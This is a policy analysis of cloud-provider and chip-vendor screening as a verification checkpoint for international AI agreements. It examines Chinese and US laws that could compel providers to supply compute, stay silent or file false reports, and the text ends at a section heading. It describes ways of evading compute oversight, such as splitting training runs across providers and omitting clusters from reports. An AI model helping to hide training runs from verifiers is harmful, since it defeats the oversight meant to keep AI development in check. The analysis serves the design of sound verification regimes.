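# Cloud Providers as Checkpoints in AI Agreements When Their Own Government Is the Violator

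## Cloud providers and chip vendors as checkpoints on AI work

A cloud provider rents out computing power in data centers it owns or operates. Developers of the largest AI models need so much computing power, or compute, that many of them rent it. Researchers and officials have proposed using the companies that supply compute as checkpoints. A provider would identify its biggest customers, track how much compute they use, report suspicious work and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Chip vendors would do something similar with the buyers of their chips.

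These proposals assume that the government wants the rules kept. But if states sign an agreement that forbids some kinds of AI work, a government may be the one that breaks it, and it may be able to give the provider orders. How effective the screening is then depends on how it works and whom the provider has to obey.

### Why large training runs pass through a few companies

To train an AI model, a developer runs a vast body of data through it and adjusts its internal values again and again. The work comes down to multiplications and additions, and engineers measure a training run by counting them:

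total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak actually reached × seconds

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 90 days at 34% of their peak. The H100's nominal peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second implies closer to 40,000 chips, so the estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. A developer with a tenth of the chips could finish the same run in about two and a half years.

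The chips also have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so developers want them in large clusters with fast links between them. Few sites can house such a cluster. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which was enough for a large training run at the time. Only a minority of those held AI chips. There are also few very large operators. Heim and colleagues name Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta and Apple in the United States, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China.

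The supply of chips is even more concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines for the most advanced production. A vendor such as Nvidia, which designs chips and has them made through this supply chain, therefore knows the first buyer of nearly everything it sells. Outsiders know less about who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them.

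Egan and Heim emphasize that cloud providers have more control over customers than chip vendors do. A vendor can check a customer only once, at the sale, because after shipping a chip abroad it can't take the chip back or control how the owner uses it. A provider keeps the hardware, sees how many hours each customer uses it, and can cut off access at any time during the contract. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because it would be hard to enforce and US companies could lose market share while China built up its own capability or found access elsewhere. Providers' finer control gave them a further reason to prefer oversight.

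### The theory of gatekeepers

Legal scholars had a theory of this kind of arrangement long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor profit from it but could have stopped it. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The standard example is accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, because many frauds cannot go ahead without an auditor's signature.

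Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought it made sense to compel gatekeepers:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to stop it on their own.
3. The gatekeeper "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could take its business.
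4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper might do. A whistleblower tells the authorities, a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. A cloud provider that screens its customers would have to do all three at different stages.

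These requirements are hard to meet even for ordinary corporate crime. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that the conditions for this are many and hard to establish.

When the suspect is a state, the condition in Kraakman's list that matters most is the gatekeeper's willingness to act. That willingness usually comes from pressure from its government, as it did in American banking. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied, though they were able to. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

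When the government is the wrongdoer, Kraakman's condition about penalties holds even more strongly, since nobody inside the country can fine the state into compliance. The gatekeeper still has the technical means to stop the work. But the government it would have to report also makes the legal rules that should induce it to look for violations and refuse the work, and can punish it for doing so. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) describes gatekeepers as private actors who usually gain nothing from the misconduct and who step in where the state's own capacity is limited. A provider with a large government contract may well gain from the misconduct, and the state in this case is unwilling to enforce the rule.

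### How customer screening works

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, modeled their proposal on banks, which have to "know their customer" before they move money. They wanted to close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the controls had kept Chinese buyers from purchasing the most advanced AI chips, but nothing stopped a Chinese company, or a front for the Chinese military, from renting the same chips over the internet. They also wanted the US government to learn who was training the most powerful models in the United States.

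Egan and Heim would require checks only for customers whose compute use reaches a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers can measure this use because they already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and an end to access for any customer who reached it without passing the checks. They expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because anyone who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team months ahead.

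Next, the provider identifies the customer. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, and lists of directors and senior managers, and checks them against government registries. Since a real company can be a front for another, the provider also has to find the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. For each of these people, it records a name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number.

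The customer then states in general terms what it wants the compute for and names anyone it will sublet to. This is the weakest step, because providers sell privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps even the provider from reading a customer's data. Egan and Heim accepted that a provider often cannot confirm the stated purpose and can only look for signs that contradict it, such as usage that looks like training from a customer who claims to be running a finished model.

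A report to the government follows if the customer fits a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's list of possible warning signs includes:

- a place on the US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations under export restrictions
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- large flows of data to or from such a country
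- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than the best current models need.

Finally, the government could direct the provider to pause or stop service, and the provider would keep records of whom it had served and whom it had refused.

In 2024 Heim, Fist, Egan and five co-authors proposed a wider role for cloud providers, as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They also examined what a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data. One thing it can learn is the type of workload. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside internet, while serving a model to the public produces a different pattern. In published experiments, classifiers using this kind of data distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues were cautious about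 that figure. The experimenters had mostly run the workloads themselves on a small range of hardware, and a 5% error rate is high when each error may lead to an investigation of a customer.

The other is the amount of compute, and they call measuring it compute accounting. A provider can calculate the most compute a customer could have used from the chips it rented and how long it had them, or estimate actual use from counters on the chips, electricity consumption and network traffic. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total. A developer might stay under the threshold with each provider by training a model for a month with one and then moving the half-finished model to another, but the rate at which it used compute would reveal what it was doing.

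Bankers call this tactic structuring when a customer splits one large deposit into several that are too small to require reporting. To detect it, providers would have to share information about their customers, which US antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggested official guidance on what competitors may share, and cryptographic methods that let two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

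All of these defenses guard against a dishonest customer. Heim and colleagues rate billing records as very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify, which seems right, but the provider writes those records and could easily change them. They do consider providers that collude with customers for commercial reasons. Many leading AI developers own their data centers or have close financial ties to the company that does, which they say creates "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They propose spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, licenses for providers and more distance between provider and customer, but a government would have to administer nearly all of these remedies.

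### What became of the proposals

The United States came close to turning a version of this into law. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, in order to counter hackers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, proposed rules to carry out both orders.

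According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, the draft would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs. It would also have let the department restrict foreign hackers' access to US cloud services. Critics on a presidential advisory committee for telecommunications thought the identity checks were too broad and would lose US providers business and reduce privacy without doing much to stop hackers.

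The rule stalled. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and AGORA, a public catalog of AI laws, still listed the draft as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of Biden-era limits on exports of AI technology. A commentary in the National Law Review concluded that, after the rescission, no US export control would restrict renting compute through the cloud. In 2026, US rules on chip exports reintroduced customer screening.

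The 2024 cloud rule would not have given a foreign inspector any information about the United States if it had taken effect. Providers would have reported on their foreign customers to a US government department, and American developers would have reported their own training runs to the same department. The rule did not let any outside body see what the US government itself was running.

Heim and colleagues wanted an international version, perhaps under a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering. They suggested that, to respect allies' privacy laws, a US provider might report a foreign customer to the government of the country where that customer was based. This is sensible when both governments want to catch rogue companies, but if the customer is working for its own government, the report goes to the violator.

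Most proposals for international AI agreements leave out provider screening. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for such agreements or for verifying them. Only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues, include know-your-customer duties for compute providers, while seven call for on-site inspectors and seven for a registry of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain the gap, and they set aside law and sovereignty to focus on technical feasibility. A likely reason for the gap is that drafters have to plan for cheating by governments, so they prefer evidence that inspectors can gather first-hand.

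### Who gives the provider its orders

Screening works well against a corporate violator, a company that breaks an agreement without its government's backing. The company's cloud provider can report it to a government that wants to know, and every part of the scheme functions roughly as Egan and Heim intended. Screening fails against a state violator, which is a government that carries out the forbidden work, orders it, or knowingly shelters a company that does it.

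What a violating state can do to a provider depends on whether it is the host state, where a data center is located, or the home state, where the provider has its headquarters. Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in the United States and data centers in many other countries, so their home and host states may give them conflicting orders. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 because US investigators had trouble getting data that American companies kept abroad.

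The worst case for a verifier (the international or foreign body that checks whether parties keep an agreement) is when the violator is both the host government, where the company's buildings and staff are, and the home government, where it is headquartered. Everyone in the company's chain of command is then within that government's reach.

If the violator is only the host of the data center, it can send police to the building and give orders to local employees, but the provider's executives in another country may notice that a cluster has disappeared from their monitoring systems, and their own government can ask them about it. If the violator is only the state where the provider is headquartered, it can order headquarters to keep quiet about a training run abroad, but the host state can still inspect the data center.

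A state may also rent compute abroad through a shell company. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for this case, out of concern about the Chinese military using American servers. The provider answers to a government that has strong reason to catch the customer, so its reports of suspicious work are useful evidence even though the customer is a state. An American provider is a much less reliable source on a secret program run by the American government, as is a Chinese provider on one run by Beijing.

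Chip vendors fit the same pattern with one difference. The vendor's home state can forbid a sale, but after delivery, whoever controls the territory where the machines are located also controls the machines.

### What a violating state needs from a provider

A government that wants to use a private data center for forbidden work needs up to three things from the company that runs it.

A government violating an AI agreement needs computing capacity, which means chips, power and usually the engineers who keep a large cluster running. It can pay a cloud provider for this like any other customer, order the provider to supply it, or seize the site. A state with its own data centers can bypass providers and needs only chips, so customer screening will not detect the work.

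A government that secretly breaks an agreement using a commercial cloud needs the provider's staff to keep quiet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often collect detailed data on how their clusters are used, which helps them improve their service. Engineers, account managers and finance staff could each notice a customer that occupies tens of thousands of chips for three months, and any of them might tell headquarters abroad, a journalist or the verifier.

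If an agreement requires the provider to report at regular intervals, the state needs the provider to file false or incomplete reports, because a missing report would itself be a warning. The falsehood can be small, such as leaving one cluster off the list, recording the run as the company's own internal use, or describing training as the routine running of a finished model. A verifier who has only the provider's figures would have trouble detecting any of this.

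A government may be able to get computing capacity, silence or a false signature from a company without getting all three. The power to take over machines does not by itself stop engineers from talking, and a law that lets officials forbid disclosure does not necessarily let them order a company to sign a statement it knows is false. If a regular report is due and the state can get capacity and silence but not a false signature, the report does not arrive, and the verifier has a reason to ask for an inspection.

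## China's National Intelligence Law and Chinese cloud firms

People who argue that a Chinese company cannot refuse its government usually cite the National Intelligence Law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted it on June 27, 2017. Most of its 32 short articles deal with how the intelligence agencies run themselves. A few would matter to a company like Alibaba or Tencent if the Chinese government wanted to use the company's data centers for AI work that an agreement forbids.

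### What the articles require

In the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), these are the provisions that affect a cloud provider most:

- Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it.
- Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation" from organizations and citizens.
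- Article 16 lets officers with the right papers enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files and other material.
- Article 17 lets them use an organization's vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings ahead of other users, or requisition them. They may install equipment of their own. Afterwards they have to return the property, pay for its use and compensate for damage.
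- Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs intelligence work. The agency can ask the person's employer to take disciplinary action, or the police can issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. Serious cases can lead to criminal charges.

Article 29 sets the same range of penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work. The law also restrains the agencies, at least on paper. They must respect people's lawful rights and may not exceed their powers, and anyone may report them if they do.

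Legislators amended the law in April 2018. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* lists that version as valid, still with 32 articles, and its summary describes the Article 14 power in the same terms. There is no sign of a later amendment, but the legislature sometimes amends many laws at once. On November 6, 2026, it amended 15 in a single decision, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) names only one of them, the Emergency Response Law.

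### The dispute over the law's force

Three weeks after the law passed, Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing, pointed out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the powers that had alarmed the press were mostly old. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 already let officers enter premises, read files and take over equipment. Tanner was more worried by a shift from "defense" to "offense". The new law obliges companies to help China's spies, whereas the 2014 law mainly obliged them to help stop foreign spies.

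Tanner also thought the drafting left companies exposed. The law does not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work", and it punishes obstruction without distinguishing it from failure to help. It gives no one an explicit right to refuse. A company that thinks a demand is improper can complain, perhaps only to the agency that made it, and the law has no procedure for suspending the demand in the meantime. He compared this with the United States, where companies have sued over intelligence requests and the gag clauses attached to them.

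The May 2017 draft of the law listed "enterprises" among those required to assist, but legislators removed the word from the final text. Tanner doubted that this would help companies much, since officers could still approach their employees as individual citizens. A company is also an "organization" on any ordinary reading.

Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and designs AI chips, needed a much narrower reading of the law. It wanted to convince US regulators that Beijing could not turn its products into spying tools, so it commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the Federal Communications Commission, the Financial Times reported. Zhong Lun concluded that Chinese law protects Huawei from having to take part in state hacking. Huawei then hired the London firm Clifford Chance to review the opinion. The review generally agreed with Zhong Lun,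 according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*.

Neither the Clifford Chance review nor the Zhong Lun opinion is strong evidence. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* quotes the review's disclaimer that it "should not be construed as constituting a legal opinion" on Chinese law, and notes that Zhong Lun's managing partner is a deputy Party secretary. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, answered the Zhong Lun opinion in March 2019 with more than ten single-spaced pages. In a post reprinted in *Huawei*, he wrote that he found the opinion unconvincing. He added that Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei, so independent scholars were split too.

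Jeremy Daum, an American scholar who translates Chinese law, argued in 2024 that critics had read too much into the law. He found no clear duty to participate actively, and he considered the enforcement weak. The wording partly supports him. Article 7 requires help only "in accordance with the law", which could mean that another law must create the specific duty, and 15 days' detention is a light penalty for defying an intelligence service.

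Daum addresses what the statute obliges a company to do, but a verifier needs to know whether the company could refuse. For that, Tanner's observations about procedure seem more important than the wording of Article 7, because a duty with vague limits is hard to resist if no independent body can rule on where the limits are. The light penalty is also weak evidence that a company could refuse, since a company deciding whether to obey would consider what else the government could do to it.

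The one reassurance Chinese officials have offered concerns work abroad. In 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, agreed that organizations had to assist intelligence work, but told reporters that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" in other countries. If Beijing kept to this policy, it would help a country hosting a Chinese provider's data center. But a government that was secretly breaking an AI agreement could also abandon the policy without announcing it.

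### Would it cover a forbidden training run?

The law requires help with intelligence work, which does not obviously include training an AI model. Article 2 describes that work as informing major national decisions and helping to prevent threats to national security. Article 11 directs the agencies to collect information on foreign-backed acts that endanger China. A weapons institute that trains a model to design missiles is not doing this work in the ordinary sense of the words, and neither is a private developer that trains a general-purpose model with the government's quiet approval.

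Some training runs would fit the law far better, such as one for a large model that reads intercepted messages. Article 22 tells the intelligence agencies to use science and technology to get better at identifying, screening and analyzing intelligence, and Article 12 would let an agency commission such a run from a cloud provider. Military intelligence has the same powers as the civilian services, so the army could commission its own intelligence models the same way.

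The government could also interpret "intelligence work" broadly. Tanner notes that Article 2 ties it to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive concept of national security", which covers economics, technology and culture as well as defense. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* likewise describes agencies that support Party rule and the state's economic and social interests. The government could argue that a strategic AI program counts as intelligence work, and a company would have trouble getting anyone to rule otherwise.

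A violating state needs computing capacity, silence and a false report. If the run does count as intelligence work, how much of that could the state get under this law?

The law is an awkward tool for obtaining computing capacity. Article 17 lets intelligence agencies requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings. It does not mention computers, although an agency could requisition the building that holds them or argue that a networked cluster is communications equipment. The agency would also have to return everything when the task was over. Article 14 looks more useful, because "necessary support" could include the labor of the engineers who keep the cluster running.

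The law is much stronger on secrecy. Article 7 requires people to keep any intelligence secret they know of, so it would bind an engineer who came across the run by accident as well as the managers who arranged it. Violating this duty can lead to detention or a criminal case.

The law's secrecy duty could have much the same effect as requiring a company to lie to a foreign inspector, although no article requires that. If an AI agreement required a provider to list all its large clusters, and one of them was running a secret intelligence project, the provider could not file a complete list without breaking Article 7. It would have to leave the cluster out or file nothing, and the government would presumably prefer the incomplete list.

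### Other security and data laws

The National Security Law of 2015 covers more kinds of work than the Intelligence Law. China Justice Observer lists its duties for citizens and organizations, which include providing "facilities or other assistance" for state security work and giving necessary support to state security bodies, the police and "relevant military organs". The listed duties aren't limited to intelligence, so they would cover a secret military training run more easily than the Intelligence Law would. Article 1, in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), gives aims that include protecting the political system and the progress of "Socialist modernization", which leaves little outside the law's reach. But the duties are so general that a company could reasonably ask exactly what they oblige it to supply.

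The Cybersecurity Law is more specific. Legislators amended it in October 2025, and the new version took effect on January 1, 2026. Article 30 of the amended text, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Network operators include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so the article clearly covers cloud providers. It requires them to help a narrower group than the National Security Law does, since it does not mention the army. The amendments also added an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and building computing infrastructure, so the government sponsors the industry that a verifier would want it to police.

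Other parts of the Cybersecurity Law would affect a provider's reports to a foreign body. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as energy, finance and telecommunications networks, must store "important data" inside China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. They must also sign secrecy agreements with suppliers of their network products and services, which could include a cloud provider. If usage records from a large AI cluster counted as important data, the government could read a provider's report before the verifier did.

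The Data Security Law of 2021 has a provision that might help a company resist. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* noted that a draft article required police and security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" before obtaining data from companies, and described this as a possible step toward limiting the Intelligence Law. The final law kept the article, along with the matching duty on companies to cooperate. The article restrains an officer who acts without authority, but it would not restrain a government that had decided at the top to break an agreement, because that government would approve its own request. The article is also about data, and a government planning a secret training run mainly wants the use of machines. The same law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies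 without official approval. An international verifier might not count as either, but an AI agreement would need to settle in advance whether the ban applies to one.

Rules against espionage and leaks add to the pressure on individual employees. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the official English text of the revised law, obliges citizens and organizations to support counterespionage work and keep it confidential. NKK's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a Swedish report on the Intelligence Law, describes a newer category called "work secrets", which covers information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. An engineer could not be sure from these rules whether it was safe to tell an inspector about an unusual customer, so the sensible course would be to say nothing.

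### The mobilization law of 2026

The most important recent change is to a different statute, the National Defense Mobilization Law, which governs how China converts civilian resources to military use. Legislators revised it on August 28, 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on October 1. It has 82 articles, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

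China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law, as published in People's Daily (人民日报), *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), allows mobilization when there is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". The revision added "development interests". The Taiwanese outlet i-Media (愛傳媒), in *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026), interprets this addition as extending the law to overseas interests, economic development and the security of technology supply chains. Under that interpretation, a foreign embargo on AI chips might justify mobilization.

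Once the state has decided to mobilize, organizations must carry out the tasks it gives them. Under Article 49, companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production must put that work ahead of everything else. Article 49 comes much closer to a power over compute than the requisition clause in the Intelligence Law does, because a cluster that trains a military model supplies technology for military research. The mobilization law's chapter on civilian resources used to provide only for requisition, in which the state borrows property and returns it. The new chapter adds expropriation, which i-Media explains as a compulsory transfer of ownership.

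A mobilization order should be hard to keep secret, because the legislature's Standing Committee has to decide on it and the president has to issue it, and a verifier would notice both. Article 14 provides a faster route when a direct threat requires an immediate response. The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can then take the necessary measures and report to the Standing Committee at the same time, but the article does not require them to tell the public. A government might use this route as legal cover for a hidden project, though it would have to claim an emergency.

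Organizations must complete preparatory work for mobilization in peacetime, and companies with assigned military production tasks must keep equipment, data, software and skilled staff in reserve and hold regular drills. Article 26 requires anyone covered by a survey of "mobilization potential" to supply true and complete information. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, Tong Xinyu (佟欣雨, 2026) interviewed two Chinese legal and military scholars, one of whom described this as a newly added legal obligation. If the surveys extend to data centers, the Chinese government will have a more reliable count of the country's AI chips than any verifier is likely to get. The law's own secrecy clause also covers state secrets and work secrets that people learn of during mobilization work.

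Analysts disagree about how much the revision changes. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research center OSW, concludes that it greatly expands the state's ability to mobilize resources quickly, including technological and digital ones, and strengthens direct control by the Communist Party and Xi, though it does not consider the revision a revolution. The Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* argues that the technology provisions are meant to let the armed forces rely on civilian infrastructure as a basic layer of support. *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, dismisses talk of war preparations and presents the revision as an overdue update of a law that no longer matched China's economy or armed forces.

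These accounts are compatible. Legislators may well have wanted only to modernize an old statute, but the result still gives the government a firmer legal claim on private computing power than before. Stan Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, advises foreign companies to reduce their exposure before any mobilization order. He notes that in 2023, when many Western firms were trying to leave Russia, the government there placed the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management".

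### Ownership, Party branches and licenses

Chinese officials may not need to cite any of these laws to obtain computing capacity, because the state owns some large cloud providers, including the carriers China Telecom and China Mobile. The Party chooses both companies' top executives, and the government could arrange to use their capacity internally. The same executives would be responsible for their company's reports to a verifier.

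Private companies are further from the state, but how much further is hard to tell from outside. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave officials far more influence than a 1% shareholder would normally have. Huawei describes itself as owned by its employees, but Balding and Clarke (2019) concluded in *Who Owns Huawei?* that the employees do not control the company in practice, whoever does. Customer screening that looks for beneficial owners would be difficult to apply to a company like this, which is a problem for US chip rules that rely on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers.

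Chinese company law also requires firms to let Communist Party organizations operate inside them. These bodies have members in management and answer to the Party outside the firm. Their role varies, and outsiders know little about it. Huawei, for example, has never explained in much detail what its Party committee does. A branch that includes the chief executive and the head of data-center operations would give a government planning a violation a private way to make requests, without a written order that could leak, while a branch that mostly organizes study sessions would be of little use.

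Licensing gives regulators a more visible way to pressure companies. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, they can fine a network operator that fails to stop the spread of banned information up to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, in the most serious cases, and can close its applications or revoke its operating license. They can also summon a company's head for an interview about security risks. Officials can use these penalties to punish a company for refusing to help with a secret AI project, even though the penalties are formally for other violations. Every large internet company handles enormous amounts of user content and has some breach that a regulator could find.

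The ride-hailing company Didi shows how much a regulator's displeasure can hurt a company. In July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York, China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws. Didi did mishandle data, and its case had nothing to do with intelligence work. Still, any cloud executive could conclude from it that going ahead with something the authorities oppose is risky.

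Government purchasing is a gentler form of pressure. Ministries, cities and state-owned companies are major cloud customers in China, and a provider that refused a sensitive request could lose their business without being told why.

These informal pressures could also lead a firm to file a false report, which the statutes do not clearly require. A manager who knows that officials can block a license, a contract or a promotion may sign an inaccurate report without a legal order. If so, amending the Intelligence Law to exempt reports to a verifier would remove one excuse for lying but leave most of the pressure in place.

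### What Chinese firms have done

Public evidence on compliance is thin, and much of it comes from interested parties. In November 2025 the press obtained a White House memo that accused Alibaba of providing technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States and of giving the authorities access to customer data. Alibaba rejected the accusations as nonsense. The US government did not publish the intelligence behind the memo, so outsiders cannot check the claims. The memo is evidence of what US officials believed, or wanted others to believe, while the two governments were competing over AI.

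The Huawei dispute had the same weakness. US officials accused the company for years of being a tool of Beijing without publishing hard evidence, and some admitted in private that they had none. This does not clear Huawei, because Article 7 would oblige the company to hide any help it gave, and the United States might keep good evidence secret to protect its sources.

Other cases of resistance are better documented. In 2019 Alibaba and Tencent were reported to have refused to give customers' loan data to Baihang, a credit-scoring company set up with the central bank's backing. Affiliates of both firms owned shares in Baihang, but the data was valuable to the firms' own lending businesses. They held out for some time. By September 2021, after regulators had stopped the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group and forced it to restructure, Ant's consumer-credit service was sending data to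 the central bank's own credit database.

The case shows that large Chinese firms do not automatically obey every official request. They bargain, and they can delay for years when a demand would cost them money and comes from an economic regulator. A demand for a secret training run would probably come instead from the army or the security services, with the leadership's support, and the company might be well paid for it. The firms in the loan-data dispute also had no duty to hide it, which is partly why it reached the press.

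A Chinese provider could not describe a security agency's demand for help without revealing a secret, so refusal and compliance would both probably leave no public trace. It is therefore impossible to estimate from the public record how often a provider would refuse, and a verifier would be unwise to infer from the lack of documented cases that there have been few demands.

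## United States powers over cloud and AI companies

American law has no counterpart to Article 7 of China's Intelligence Law, which requires everyone to help the intelligence services and keep that help secret. The US government has several narrower powers, each with its own purpose, procedure and secrecy rules. Most of them let it obtain data. It would need a different kind of power, or a company willing to sell, to get a private company's chips for a forbidden training run.

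### Powers over data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification describing how they would choose targets and handle what they collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, could approve the certification for up to a year. The government could then send directives to "electronic communication service providers". Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* describes a directive as compulsory legal process. It also reports that the court had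 approved collection related to counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international narcotics.

A provider that receives a directive must supply the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection, and must keep the collection secret. "Facilities" here means somewhere to intercept or copy messages, so the government could not lawfully use a directive to obtain a cluster for training a model.

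Cloud providers fell under section 702 from the start, because the definition of a provider included companies that offer the public remote storage or processing. Some data center operators offer neither, and only lease space, power and cooling to tenants who own the machines. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company was outside the definition, and the New York Times later reported that the company ran a data center for cloud computing. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the definition to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places like homes, hotels and restaurants. The new definition covers companies that lease data center space for AI. Critics argued that the change could greatly expand surveillance, CyberScoop reported.

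Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but directives already in force continue until they run out. The Congressional Research Service notes that providers can still challenge these directives, the court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying them, and companies keep their protection from lawsuits. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

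In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to revive the law before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill. Two Republican committee chairs had already asked the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

This law could also expose the verifier's own communications. Most of its inspectors would be foreigners, many would work abroad, and "foreign governments" is one of the approved categories. If the inspectors kept their email with an American cloud provider, the US government might be able to make the provider secretly hand it over while that provider was also reporting to them.

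Under the CLOUD Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data it controls, even from a server abroad, once investigators have the warrant or other order that US law requires. If the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia, the provider can ask a court to cancel or change the demand. A court can forbid the provider from telling the customer about the demand. Investigators could use the act to get stored usage logs from an American-owned data center in Dublin, but not to use its chips.

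Without a judge's approval, a senior FBI official can use a national security letter to obtain a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications provider, but not the contents of messages. The FBI can forbid the company from revealing the letter if the official certifies that disclosure might harm national security or an investigation. The company can require the government to justify this ban in court.

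All these secrecy rules apply only to demands for data, so they would not stop an engineer from talking about a suspicious training run she noticed, whereas China's Article 7 might. To keep a run secret, the US government would have to classify it. Employees who work on classified projects hold security clearances and sign nondisclosure agreements, and they can go to prison for leaks. The Espionage Act of 1917 might also apply to an engineer who had signed nothing, but she would be harder to prosecute.

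### Powers over computing capacity

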